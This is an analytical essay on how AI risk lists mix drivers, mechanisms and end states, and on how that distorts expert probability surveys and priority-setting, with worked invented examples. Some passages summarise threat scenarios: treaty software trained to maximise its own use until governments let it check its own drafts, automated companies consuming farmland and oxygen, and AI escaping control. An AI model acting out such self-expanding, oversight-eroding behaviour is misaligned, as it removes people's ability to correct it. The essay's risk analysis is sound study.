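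Lock-in also removes the means of correcting other mistakes. Suppose a government with a mistaken theory of farming ruins a country's soil. Normally, critics complain, the government falls and its successor tries something else. If the regime is locked in, nobody can replace it or change its policy, so a recoverable harm becomes permanent. In the terms of Hendrycks and Mazeika's longer risk equation, lock-in reduces the ability to cope. It is therefore a driver here, because it makes a lasting disaster more likely, apart from any harm it does itself. An analyst who treats lock-in only as a final outcome will underestimate how much preventing it would reduce other risks.

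Mass unemployment isn't one of the sixteen entries, but it appears in the 2023 chapter on races. It is a harm in itself, and Hendrycks and colleagues also treat it as a cause of further harm, since it could make people dependent on whoever owns the AI systems. In their 2022 guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that displaced workers might find it hard to get back into automated industries, which leads towards enfeeblement.

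Something can lead to a worse harm even when it does little harm itself. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, sometimes enough to retire on, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Unemployment does little harm in that story, but it still moves control of the economy from people to machines. A government that compensated everyone well would address unemployment as an end state but not as a mechanism. Passing the harm test therefore doesn't make something an end state, because it may still lead to a worse harm.

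### Risks and harms

Pownall and Kanayama (2025) make a related complaint in *Risks vs. Harms*, an opinion piece for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Pownall founded AIAAIC, which has studied taxonomies of AI risks and harms, and Kanayama is a privacy lawyer who contributes to it. They think industry and academia regularly confuse risks (negative impacts still to come) with harms (damage or loss that has already happened). They say, for example, that a Microsoft taxonomy classifies "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. They also say that Critch and Russell list "security breaches" as a type of harm alongside monetary loss and reputational damage, although a breach may cause harm but isn't harmful in itself.

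Their definitions are unusual. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a risk as the combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. Harm is then part of a risk, rather than what a risk becomes once it has happened.

The charge against Critch and Russell is mostly unfair. None of their six types is a security breach, and their argument doesn't use the phrase. The phrase probably comes from a chart in a draft of NIST's guidance, which they reproduced to mark the harms they count as society-scale. Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, quotes the guidance as listing three harms to an organisation: harm to its operations, harm "from security breaches or monetary loss" and harm to its reputation. This matches Pownall and Kanayama's list too closely to be a coincidence. In this wording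 the breach is the source of the harm, so even the original list doesn't clearly call a breach a harm.

A stronger objection is to Critch and Russell's wording, because they present the same six types both as "risk types" and as a way of classifying harms. This imprecision causes little confusion, since their tree shows that they sort harms by who was accountable for them.

Pownall and Kanayama's distinction between risks and harms is also no substitute for causal roles, because whether something has happened yet doesn't determine where it lies on a causal path. The competition that hurried the Ford Pinto into production was a driver even though it is over, and enfeeblement would be an end state even if it never happens. However, when Pownall and Kanayama object that a breach can cause harm without being harmful, they are using something very like the harm test. Their Microsoft example, an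 inadequate fail-safe, fails that test because it hurts nobody when nothing else goes wrong. They warn that confusing the terms may lead to misguided laws and the neglect of present harms, which is plausible, but they don't give a case in which it did.

### Loops

Sorting entries into drivers, mechanisms and end states closely resembles drawing the chains from root cause to failure that Hendrycks and Mazeika object to. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and others, they regard safety as an emergent property, one that depends on how the parts of a system interact and doesn't belong to any one part. If researchers always had to show a direct link between their work and some failure, they would get little credit for improving a company's attitude to safety or for preventing alarm fatigue, in which operators ignore alarms because there are too many.

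Critch and Russell describe a scenario that would be hard to draw as a causal chain. Neighbouring governments adopt software to help them negotiate laws and treaties. Its developers train it to increase its own use, which they treat as a sign of good performance. The software becomes good at settling small disputes, which relieves the officials involved, but the governments' agreements grow increasingly complex. Soon the governments depend on the software for foreign affairs. Trade slowly declines, wars become more frequent, and no country can negotiate its way out.

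In the treaty example, dependence on the software also weakens oversight. As the treaties get longer, fewer officials can tell whether a clause is sensible, and young diplomats see no point in learning. The governments then have the software check its own drafts. With nobody left to object, the next treaty is even longer, and the governments hand over more of the work. Weaker oversight speeds up delegation, which deepens dependence and weakens oversight further. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar pattern across society, in which the only feasible answer to problems that AI has compounded may be to rely on AI even more. Dependence is both a cause and an effect in such a loop, so it has no single causal role.

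The strength of the loop matters too. Suppose a ministry has 100 tasks and gives ten of them to AI systems in the first year. Its staff lose some skill, and each year the ministry hands over half as many new tasks as the year before. The total rises from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and never exceeds 20. If it instead hands over 1.2 times as many each year, the total rises from 10 to 22 to about 36, and by the seventh year AI systems do all 100 tasks. The same entries with the same roles would describe both cases, although only the second leads to complete dependence.

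The best answer to Hendrycks and Mazeika is to assign roles only relative to a stated pathway. An analyst first writes down where the pathway starts and ends, then identifies the role each entry plays in it. If the ministry's pathway ends in complete dependence, its partial dependence in the third year is a mechanism and complete dependence is the end state. The analyst can still show the loop by drawing an arrow from partial dependence back to further delegation.

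Enfeeblement can have different roles in different works without either work being wrong, because they describe different paths. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a path that ends in enfeeblement. In Critch and Russell's story of the Production Web, people depend on automated companies for their basic needs and so cannot stop them when they begin to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. That path can end in extinction, and dependence is a mechanism along the way.

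The answer requires extra work, because nobody can code a list once and reuse the result for every purpose. Sixteen entries and four end states require up to 64 verdicts. The answer also only partly meets the objection. An arrow on a diagram can show that a loop exists but not whether its effects die down or keep growing, and if a danger does come from the interaction of everything with everything else, choosing one path leaves some of it out.

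Sorting entries by their role on a causal path also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the path. After an accident, a company could start the path with a customer who ignored the instructions. The customer's carelessness would then be the driver, and the company's hurry to beat a competitor wouldn't appear at all, even though every role on the path might be correctly assigned. A regulator who started two years earlier, when the company cut its testing short, would find a different driver and probably want a different remedy.

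## Estimating likelihood from a mixed list

Surveys of AI risk often give experts a list and ask how likely each entry is to lead to a catastrophe. Readers may want to add up the resulting percentages. If the list mixes drivers, mechanisms and end states, the total can be badly wrong even if every expert answers every question correctly, because a single catastrophe can involve one of each and would then be counted in all three percentages.

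### An invented chain

The numbers in this example are invented. The probability of a race between AI developers is 0.8. If there is a race, the probability that people hand key functions to AI systems is 0.5, and without a race it is 0.1. Irreversible enfeeblement, the only catastrophe in the example, follows a handover with probability 0.2.

The chain is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary worlds. A race happens in 800 of them, and 400 of those worlds hand over key functions. So do 20 of the 200 worlds without a race. That makes 420 handovers, and a fifth of them, 84, end in irreversible enfeeblement. The risk of catastrophe is therefore 8.4%:

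0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08 + 0.004 = 0.084

Suppose survey respondents separately estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that involves the race, one that involves the handover, and one that involves enfeeblement. The right answers are 8%, 8.4% and 8.4%, because 80 of the 84 catastrophes followed a race and all 84 included a handover and enfeeblement. These add up to 24.8%, nearly three times the real risk of 8.4%, because the sum counts 80 of the catastrophes three times and the other four twice.

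Real surveys are rarely worded this precisely. Experts asked how likely a catastrophe "from" a race is can interpret the question in several ways, and all of the answers below are correct for the invented chain.

| Question | Race | Handover | Enfeeblement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to happen? | 80% | 42% | 8.4% |
| How likely is a catastrophe that involves it? | 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| If it happens, how likely is a catastrophe? | 10% | 20% | 100% |
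| How far would the risk fall if somebody prevented it? | 6.4 points | 8.4 points | 8.4 points |

(The 6.4 points assume that a world in which somebody prevented the race would be like the worlds that never had one, where the risk is 2%.)

The top two questions have the same answer for enfeeblement, because that end state is itself the catastrophe. For the race, which is a driver, the answers differ by a factor of ten, so two experts who agree on both answers could still give 80% and 8% if each answers a different question.

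### What the sum means

For any list, if each expert gives the probability of a catastrophe that involves a different entry, the sum of their answers is the expected number of entries involved. In the example, the 84 catastrophes in 1,000 worlds involve entries a total of 248 times, an average of 0.248 per world. The sum equals the probability of a catastrophe only if no two entries can be involved in the same one.

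What the answers do provide is a range:

largest answer ≤ probability of at least one catastrophe ≤ sum of the answers (or 1, if the sum is greater)

This assumes that every catastrophe involves something on the list. The lower limit holds because a catastrophe of any kind is at least as likely as one of a particular kind. The upper limit (Boole's inequality) holds because overlaps can only make the sum too large. In the invented chain, the limits are 8.4% and 24.8%. The real risk is 8.4% because the entries are nested, so every catastrophe that involves the race also involves the handover.

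The sum also depends on how finely the author divides a path. If the author adds "loss of skills" between the handover and enfeeblement, as a step that all 84 catastrophes pass through, the sum rises to 33.2% even though the world is no more dangerous. The largest answer is still 8.4%.

Lists that contain only end states can also have overlapping entries, since one war might both kill millions of people and end democracy. An analyst can investigate whether those entries overlap, but when a list includes several steps of the same path, some overlap is certain.

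### Estimates from 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to put probabilities on the entries of an AI risk list. The team, mostly from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

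The experts rated the 24 subdomains of Slattery and colleagues' domain taxonomy, which is a mixed list. Each rated only the subdomains they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, asked them to assume business as usual, with no additional measures against AI risks, and to answer "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur from" the risk between 2025 and 2030.

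Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy, in one of eight other areas. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the most severe level applied. This definition covers much more than the existential catastrophes discussed earlier, since $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output.

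Saeri and colleagues report these averages for the five entries with the highest expected severity. The causal roles in the last column are judgements based on the definitions the experts saw.

| Entry | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval | Causal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | Mechanism |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | Mechanism and end state |
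| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | Mechanism or end state |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | Driver |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | Mechanism |

The intervals overlap so much that we can infer little from the order of the five. They also reflect only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, and don't account for the possibility that the experts are all wrong in the same direction.

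Of the 24 entries, 18 averaged at least 10%. Governance failure, another driver, averaged about 14%. The entries most relevant to enfeeblement are loss of human agency and overreliance, which ranked only 20th by severity. One expert gave loss of human agency a 10% chance of catastrophe, citing gradual disempowerment and value lock-in.

Each expert divided 100 points among the levels, so a figure of 21.5% means that they gave the catastrophic level 21.5 points on average. That could happen if every expert gave it about 20 points, or if about a fifth gave it all 100 and the rest gave it none. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, mislabels the bars as the percentage of experts who chose "catastrophic".

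### Overlapping entries

Some of the overlap in the Delphi study follows from the definitions. Competitive dynamics can cause a catastrophe only through an unsafe system, and that system probably belongs under another entry, such as dangerous capabilities or lack of robustness. The 16.6% for competition is therefore unlikely to be a separate share of the total.

Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the risks in the taxonomy overlap. In the supplement, they say that Slattery and colleagues designed the taxonomy so that its entries would not overlap, and that the experts needed clearly distinct risks to rate. But in a footnote to the main text, they say that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Filing each risk under a single heading stops a database from counting a document's entry twice, but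 a real catastrophe can still fit several headings.

The experts' written comments show that some of them counted harm from one entry when scoring another. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, saying that it directly causes other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment. Another revised the scores for competitive dynamics after reading the other participants' comments, arguing that severe scenarios often start with corner-cutting and pressure to deploy. Experts cited losses from scams in comments on both fraud and false information, each time as evidence that the entry had already reached the catastrophic level.

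How likely, then, is at least one catastrophe from the five entries in the table? The figures allow very different answers.

| If the five kinds of catastrophe are | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| Nested, so that the likeliest includes all the others | 21.5% |
| Independent | 63.0% |
| Mutually exclusive | 89.9% |

The independent case multiplies the chances of escaping each catastrophe and subtracts the result from 1:

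1 − 0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872 = 0.630

The answers for the 18 entries that reached 10% add up to at least 219.9%, so the entries cannot all be mutually exclusive. The largest answer is still 21.5%. The survey is therefore compatible with any probability from about one in five to near certainty that at least one of the entries occurs. That range cannot be narrowed without knowing how the entries relate.

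Saeri and colleagues make the same point in a footnote. They say they did not ask about the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated, so the 18 entries do not show that the experts expect at least one catastrophe. Positive correlation generally makes the probability of at least one catastrophe lower than the figure calculated by assuming independence, though the study cannot show how much lower. Readers can easily miss this caveat if they start with MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose first finding is that 18 of the 24 risks reach 10%.

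Saeri and colleagues wanted to help governments and companies decide which risks to address, which did not require a total. To that end, they also asked experts about the effect of mitigations and about their greatest concerns. A familiar list with a definition for every entry made the answers comparable. The experts already had to rate each risk in two scenarios and judge who was vulnerable and who was responsible, and asking how the 24 entries overlap would have added 276 questions for the pairs alone.

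### Forecasting tournaments and the missing baseline

Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures than their panel did, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap may come from differing definitions, since one tournament they cite counted only events that killed at least 800 million people. But they also give reasons to think their panel's estimates are high. Specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and each participant rated only their own field. However, they say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms.

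The study also has no baseline without AI. When Slattery (2026) announced it in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. If they hardly changed, he wrote, AI might not have increased the risks, but just become associated with them because people are putting it into everything.

Some of the experts had the same worry. One asked whether to rate harm in absolute terms or in comparison with a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula that estimates kidney function. The formula works less well for certain patients, who therefore miss out on transplants and may die waiting. But if the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance won't cover, it is unclear how many of those deaths the formula causes. Another expert pointed out that if a million software engineers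 earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, they would lose $100 billion in total. That loss is catastrophic on the scale even if society as a whole benefits from AI.

Whether a harm crosses the threshold can depend on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that cybercrime would cost $90 billion over five years without AI and $110 billion with it. An expert who counts all cybercrime that involves AI could call this catastrophic, while one who counts only what AI adds would arrive at $20 billion, which might fall below the threshold. The same choice arises with a race, where an expert could estimate either the likelihood of a catastrophe that involves a race or how far the risk would fall without one.

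Experts may have disagreed about this more than the averages suggest. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion over five years. Anyone who accepts this and takes the scale literally should consider catastrophic harm nearly certain, but the average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%. Most raters must have doubted the figure, subtracted a baseline or been thinking of something worse than financial losses.

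### When a slow path looks small

A mixed list can also make a danger look smaller than it is. Suppose three people rate the invented chain and try not to count anything twice. The person rating the race decides that a race hurts nobody by itself and answers 0%. The person rating the handover thinks the lasting damage belongs under enfeeblement and also answers 0%. The person rating enfeeblement leaves races out because they have their own entry, imagines people who delegate only for convenience, and answers 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The three answers add up to less than a quarter of the real 8.4%, because most of the danger isn't counted under any entry.

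Some Delphi participants reasoned in this way. One rated lack of transparency low because other entries captured its consequences better. Another described multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right. A third called the same interactions a possible key mechanism for the loss of human agency. These are sensible views about causes, but participants could record them only in the survey's comments.

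Averaging raters' estimates can combine answers to different questions. If half the raters give an AI race 8% because they include everything it leads to, and the other half give it 0% because they consider it harmless alone, the average is 4%, which no rater believes and which answers neither version of the question. Overcounting and undercounting may partly cancel out in a survey, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

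Thresholds make the problem worse for slow failures. Imagine that gradual delegation to AI systems costs $240 billion over five years, and that experts attribute a quarter of it each to competition, governance failure, overreliance and loss of human agency. Each entry then accounts for $60 billion, which is below the $100 billion limit, although the process as a whole is far above it. (By an oddity of the scale, $60 billion has no level at all, because "severe" financial losses end at $10 billion.)

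Saeri and colleagues recognise that people may find it easier to imagine an attack reaching the thresholds than a gradual social or economic change. A five-year horizon can further lower estimates for gradual change, because a society could spend those years giving up skills it will later need but suffer most of the harm after 2030. Even a rater who foresaw this should then give it a low figure.

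### Experiments on lists and judgement

The problems described so far come from what the questions mean. Psychologists have also shown that the way a list divides a subject can change what people believe, or at least the estimates they give.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many failures out of every 100 belonged to each branch. Other groups saw the diagram with three of the named branches removed. Failures from those branches should then have been counted under "all other problems", but most of them were not.

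| Branches removed | Share for "all other problems" implied by the full diagram | Share people gave |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |

People largely failed to notice what was missing and spread its share over the branches they could see. Car mechanics made the same error, so knowledge of the subject was not enough to prevent it. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two. A list that gives one path several entries is therefore a concern. A list that leaves out slow failures for simplicity is equally worrying, because readers are unlikely to make up for the omission.

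In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied how people's estimates change when a category is split into named parts. Some participants estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Others estimated the parts separately and gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although they cover the same deaths as the single category.

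According to Tversky and Koehler, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. A description gains support from whatever evidence comes to mind, and the judged probability is its share of the total:

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

Naming the parts of a hypothesis can remind people of evidence they had overlooked and so increase its support. If "an AI accident" has a support of 2 and the alternative has 8, the judged probability of an accident is 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20%. If naming two kinds of accident brings to mind 1.5 units of support for each, the judged probability rises to 3 ÷ (3 + 8), or about 27%.

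This effect is separate from the double counting in the invented chain. Each death in Tversky and Koehler's list has only one main cause, so the three answers should add up to 58%, and the extra 15 points come from people's judgement. In the chain, every answer is right and the excess comes entirely from adding nested entries. A survey with a long mixed list could have both problems.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a related bias in five studies. When people distribute probability over a set of categories, they seem to start with equal shares and then adjust too little, so their answers depend on how many categories they are given. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

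A hypothetical expert believes that a catastrophe has a probability of 4%. When she gives her estimate, she starts by dividing the probability equally among the listed categories, then moves only three quarters of the way to her real belief. With two categories, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", she starts at 50% and ends at 15.5%. With five, she starts at 20% and ends at 8%, and with ten, she starts at 10% and ends at 5.5%.

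A bias towards equal shares could matter for the Delphi study. An even split across five levels of harm would put 20% on each, and the averages for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks are 21.5% and 21.0%. That may be a coincidence. If the experts had spread their points evenly, the average severity would have been 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, but the five entries in the table scored between 3.44 and 3.49. Still, such a bias would raise the estimates of anyone who thought catastrophe very unlikely, and it would make the 24 entries look more alike than the experts believe they are.

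The effects of pruning and unpacking are harder to apply to AI. In the car experiment, the shares of all the causes had to add up to 100, so when one was removed, its share had to go to the remaining causes. The Delphi participants could rate each of the 24 risks without lowering any other, so leaving out an entry might have had little effect on the rest. Splitting an entry might still have drawn more attention to it.

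Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment comparing the estimates people give after seeing different taxonomies of AI risk. They could run one without much difficulty by randomly giving one group a mixed list, another a list of end states and a third no list, then asking all three for the probability of at least one catastrophe. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much a mixed list changes experts' estimates, or whether it raises or lowers them.

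### Is a race the most likely cause?

Hendrycks and colleagues made the AI race a main category in 2023 because they think failing to end such races is the most likely reason for an existential catastrophe. A reader could take this to mean that a race is a more likely disaster than malicious use, organisational accidents or rogue AIs.

A driver is not an alternative to what it causes, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two is the likelier source of catastrophe. In the example of a leaked AI system, the catastrophe belongs to three of the four categories. Asking which of the three is the likeliest is like asking whether a courier crashed because of his deadlines or because he fell asleep.

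The claim makes more sense as a statement about how many catastrophes involve a race. In the invented chain, 80 of the 84 catastrophes (95%) involve a race, but all 84 involve a handover, so the race is not the most common factor. Drivers of the same kind, such as competition and convenience, are easier to compare. Hendrycks and colleagues may well be right that competition plays a part in more catastrophes than convenience does.

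It can also be a claim about prevention. Preventing the race in the invented chain would lower the risk from 8.4% to 2%, averting 64 of the 84 catastrophes. But removing a more common cause doesn't always prevent more catastrophes. Suppose, in another invented example, that 60 of 100 catastrophes involve a race and 50 involve an AI system that escapes control, with some involving both. If 40 of the 60 would have happened without the race, only a little later, stopping races would avert 20, while solving the control problem could avert up to 50.

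Competitive dynamics came below three other entries in the Delphi study's table, but that can't settle whether Hendrycks and colleagues are right. The experts were estimating the likelihood of harm above a fairly low threshold within five years, while the overview's claim is about existential catastrophe at any time. Competition may also account for part of the higher figures for dangerous capabilities and weapons. Testing the claim would require a survey in which experts estimate the likelihood of an existential catastrophe both with a race and without one.

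## Setting priorities from a mixed list

Governments and companies can't work on every risk at once, so they often rank them, usually by multiplying each risk's likelihood by its impact. Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks this way and divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

The rule works well enough for separate risks. If a warehouse has a 2% chance of a fire that would cost $1 million and a 10% chance of a burglary that would cost $50,000, the expected losses are $20,000 and $5,000, so the fire deserves more attention. The rule fails when two entries lie on the same pathway, because the same harm then counts towards both.

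### Ranking the steps of one path

In the invented chain, the probability of a race is 0.8. People hand over key functions with probability 0.5 if there is a race and 0.1 if there isn't, and a handover ends in irreversible enfeeblement with probability 0.2. The total risk is therefore 8.4%.

Suppose irreversible enfeeblement counts as 100 units of harm. If we count only the harm each entry does alone, the expected harm is 0 for the race and the handover, and 8.4 for enfeeblement. If we also count each entry's consequences, it is 8 for the race, and 8.4 for both the handover and enfeeblement. A budget divided in proportion to expected harm would give the race nothing under the first method and about a third under the second. Neither share depends on how much good the money would do.

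It is more useful to ask how much the risk would fall if somebody changed one part of the chain. For example, preventing the race would leave only the 2% that comes from convenience.

| Change | Risk afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | 2% | 6.4 points |
| A race becomes half as likely | 5.2% | 3.2 points |
| A handover becomes half as likely to be irreversible | 4.2% | 4.2 points |

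Removing the race reduces the risk most here, but it is a much bigger change than halving a probability. If we compare halving the chance of a race with halving the chance of an irreversible handover, the handover is the better target. Every catastrophe in this chain passes through it, so halving its chance halves the whole risk. Halving the chance of a race doesn't reduce the risk from people who delegate for convenience.

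### Two catastrophes from one race

The comparison changes when the same driver leads to more than one end state. Suppose that the race also pushes armed forces to hand decisions to automated weapons, with the same probabilities as before, and that a fifth of these military handovers end in a war from which the world never recovers.

The expected number of catastrophes is now 2 × 0.084, or 0.168. Without the race it would be 2 × 0.02, or 0.04. Removing the race therefore averts 0.128 expected catastrophes, which is more than anyone could avert by abolishing either enfeeblement or the war. (These are expected numbers, not probabilities, so a world that suffers both counts twice.)

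Preventing the race would reduce expected harm by 0.128, but no single row of a list shows that figure. Enfeeblement and the war each have an expected value of 0.084. The race has a value of 0 if raters count only direct harm, and 0.16 if they count every catastrophe that follows a race. The value of 0.16 overstates what prevention would achieve, because 0.032 of it would have happened anyway.

Partly reducing racing also looks more valuable than before. Halving the chance of a race now averts 0.064 expected catastrophes, while halving the chance that a civilian handover becomes irreversible still averts only 0.042. Each further end state that a race contributes to would add another 0.032 to the value of halving its chance. Rating the entries on a list one at a time will tend to undervalue a driver that contributes to more than one end state.

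Drivers should not always come first, because some are very hard to change. Suppose a fixed budget could pay either for talks between governments, which would lower the chance of a race from 0.8 to 0.7, or for staff who keep doing some of the work by hand, which would lower the chance that a civilian handover becomes irreversible from 0.2 to 0.15. The talks would avert 0.016 expected catastrophes and the staff 0.021. The staff are the better buy, although the race contributes to both catastrophes and the staff help with only one. If the race contributed to three, the talks would avert 0.024 and be the better buy.

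What matters for priorities is therefore the reduction a measure achieves for its cost:

value of a measure = (expected harm without it − expected harm with it) ÷ cost

A list that gives each risk's likelihood and impact doesn't show how much a measure would reduce the risk or what the measure would cost. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask survey participants which measures would work, what those would cost or how easily each risk could be reduced, so their ranking reflects perceived danger. They add that a catastrophic risk nobody can mitigate might call for a moratorium on development, while a moderate risk that is very easy to fix might call for a different response.

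### The case for listing drivers beside outcomes

The best argument for a mixed list is that it shows people where they can act. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their four categories with this in mind. Their remedies for the AI race include regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI systems. Each chapter describes what the world would look like if people had dealt with its source of risk. Their later call for broad measures as well as targeted ones serves the same purpose, because a broad measure often acts on a driver.

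A list of only end states would do this job badly. In the example with two catastrophes, it would have rows for enfeeblement and war, but nothing to suggest that one treaty might make both less likely. The experiments with car faults also showed that readers are poor at noticing what a list leaves out, so a regulator may never think about competition if it has no entry.

Hendrycks and colleagues also say that some of the catastrophes they describe are incompatible with each other and that some are more likely than others. They present the paper as an exercise in asking what could go wrong. The entries in such a list need not fit together or appear in order of importance.

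This answers the complaint that a driver has no place on a list of risks, but it does not show how to divide a budget between the entries. Listing the remedies separately can make that harder. For example, one remedy for malicious use is to restrict access to the most dangerous models. But Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that when many groups could release something dangerous, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody. Competition, which is covered in another chapter, can make such a release more likely, so it partly determines how much restricting access helps.

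A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. Public control of general-purpose AI might slow a corporate race, but it could give one government great power over everyone else. The overview separately covers the risk that regimes will use censorship and mass surveillance to concentrate power irreversibly. Someone who judges public control only by its effect on the race would miss this risk.

Coverage is also a problem. If the list is meant to show where people can intervene, convenience belongs on it as much as competition does, because it also leads people to delegate. The overview mentions convenience only in a paragraph on enfeeblement. The defence is convincing if people use the list as a menu of possible measures, provided that it includes all the important drivers. It is much weaker if they use the list as a ranking.

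### What experts expect mitigation to achieve

The Delphi study contains some evidence about change. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to consider both business as usual and a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. Average severity was lower in the second scenario for all 24 entries, by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale.

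The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the entries. The last column is calculated from rounded figures, so it is approximate.

| Entry | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
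| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities both fell by about ten points, although competitive dynamics started lower. Five entries stayed above 10%: the other three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No entry fell below 5%.

The survey does not show that competition is the easiest of the four to reduce. Saeri and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why some estimates fell more than others: the experts may think those risks are easier to mitigate, mitigation may already be under way, or a high estimate may have more room to fall. The survey results don't show which reason applies. However, room to fall does not fully explain the result for competition, since the other three entries in the table all started higher and lost a smaller share.

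The wording of the scenario may explain some of it. An expert who rated competition had to imagine companies and governments making sensible efforts on safety, but an AI race is largely a situation in which they fail to make those efforts, so the scenario assumes that the problem is partly solved. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that specific figures, such as a share of national income, would anchor the experts' answers. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

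The reductions also overlap. In the original invented chain, suppose each entry's score is the probability of a catastrophe that involves it. Abolishing the race lowers its own score from 8% to 0, and the handover and enfeeblement scores from 8.4% to 2% each. Together the three scores fall by 20.8 points, but the actual risk of catastrophe falls by only 6.4 points. Adding up the benefits of mitigation across a mixed list can therefore be the same mistake as adding up the risks.

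A cut-off of 10% can produce an odd set of priorities. Saeri and colleagues use it as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move an entry across it. A large fall under mitigation is a reason to mitigate a risk, but a reader who prioritised only the five entries still above 10% would drop competition, which fell below that level only because the experts imagined people acting to reduce it.

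Experts often attributed the persistence of the entries that stayed high to structural causes, such as economies of scale in computing and feedback between commercial and political power. One expert called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. MIT's public summary concludes that safeguards on AI models may not be enough, and that competition policy and labour protections may also be needed.

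The same summary lists competition between companies or countries among the structural forces that may keep other risks high. This is hard to reconcile with the low figure for competition if the entries are read as separate risks. It is easier to reconcile if competition is a cause of the other risks and the experts disagreed about how much of it would remain.

Ending a race could make power centralization worse. If one company wins so decisively that its rivals give up, competition between developers ends, but the winner may control the most powerful AI systems in the world. A treaty that slows every developer could reduce competition just as much but would lead to a different end state. Policies therefore can't be judged only by how much they reduce a driver.

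### What worries the experts most

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose the three entries that concerned them most over the same five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If every expert chose three of the 24 entries, an average entry would get 12.5%. The top choice got about twice that, but nearly three quarters of the experts did not choose it.

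Overreliance, meaning that people trust or depend on AI too much, ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. The difference may arise because only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity, whereas everyone could name it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside a person's own field may seem more striking, or that the experts care about something the severity scale does not fully capture.

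The second suggestion fits where overreliance sits on a causal path. A person may think dependence on AI does modest damage by itself but worry about what it leads to. The results can't confirm this, because respondents weren't asked to give reasons for their concern.

Slow dangers may also rank lower by severity because, as Saeri and colleagues warn, gradual change is harder to picture on the scale than an attack. But this can't be the full explanation, because power centralization and inequality are also gradual and both stayed above 10% under mitigation. Anyone setting priorities should look at both rankings and, where they differ widely, ask the experts what they meant.

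### Which entries became thresholds

A company's safety policy is more direct evidence of what it has decided to watch than a survey of expert opinion. Several AI companies have published thresholds, which describe abilities or uses that call for stronger protection once an AI system reaches them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also names particular risks for the developers of the most capable models to manage.

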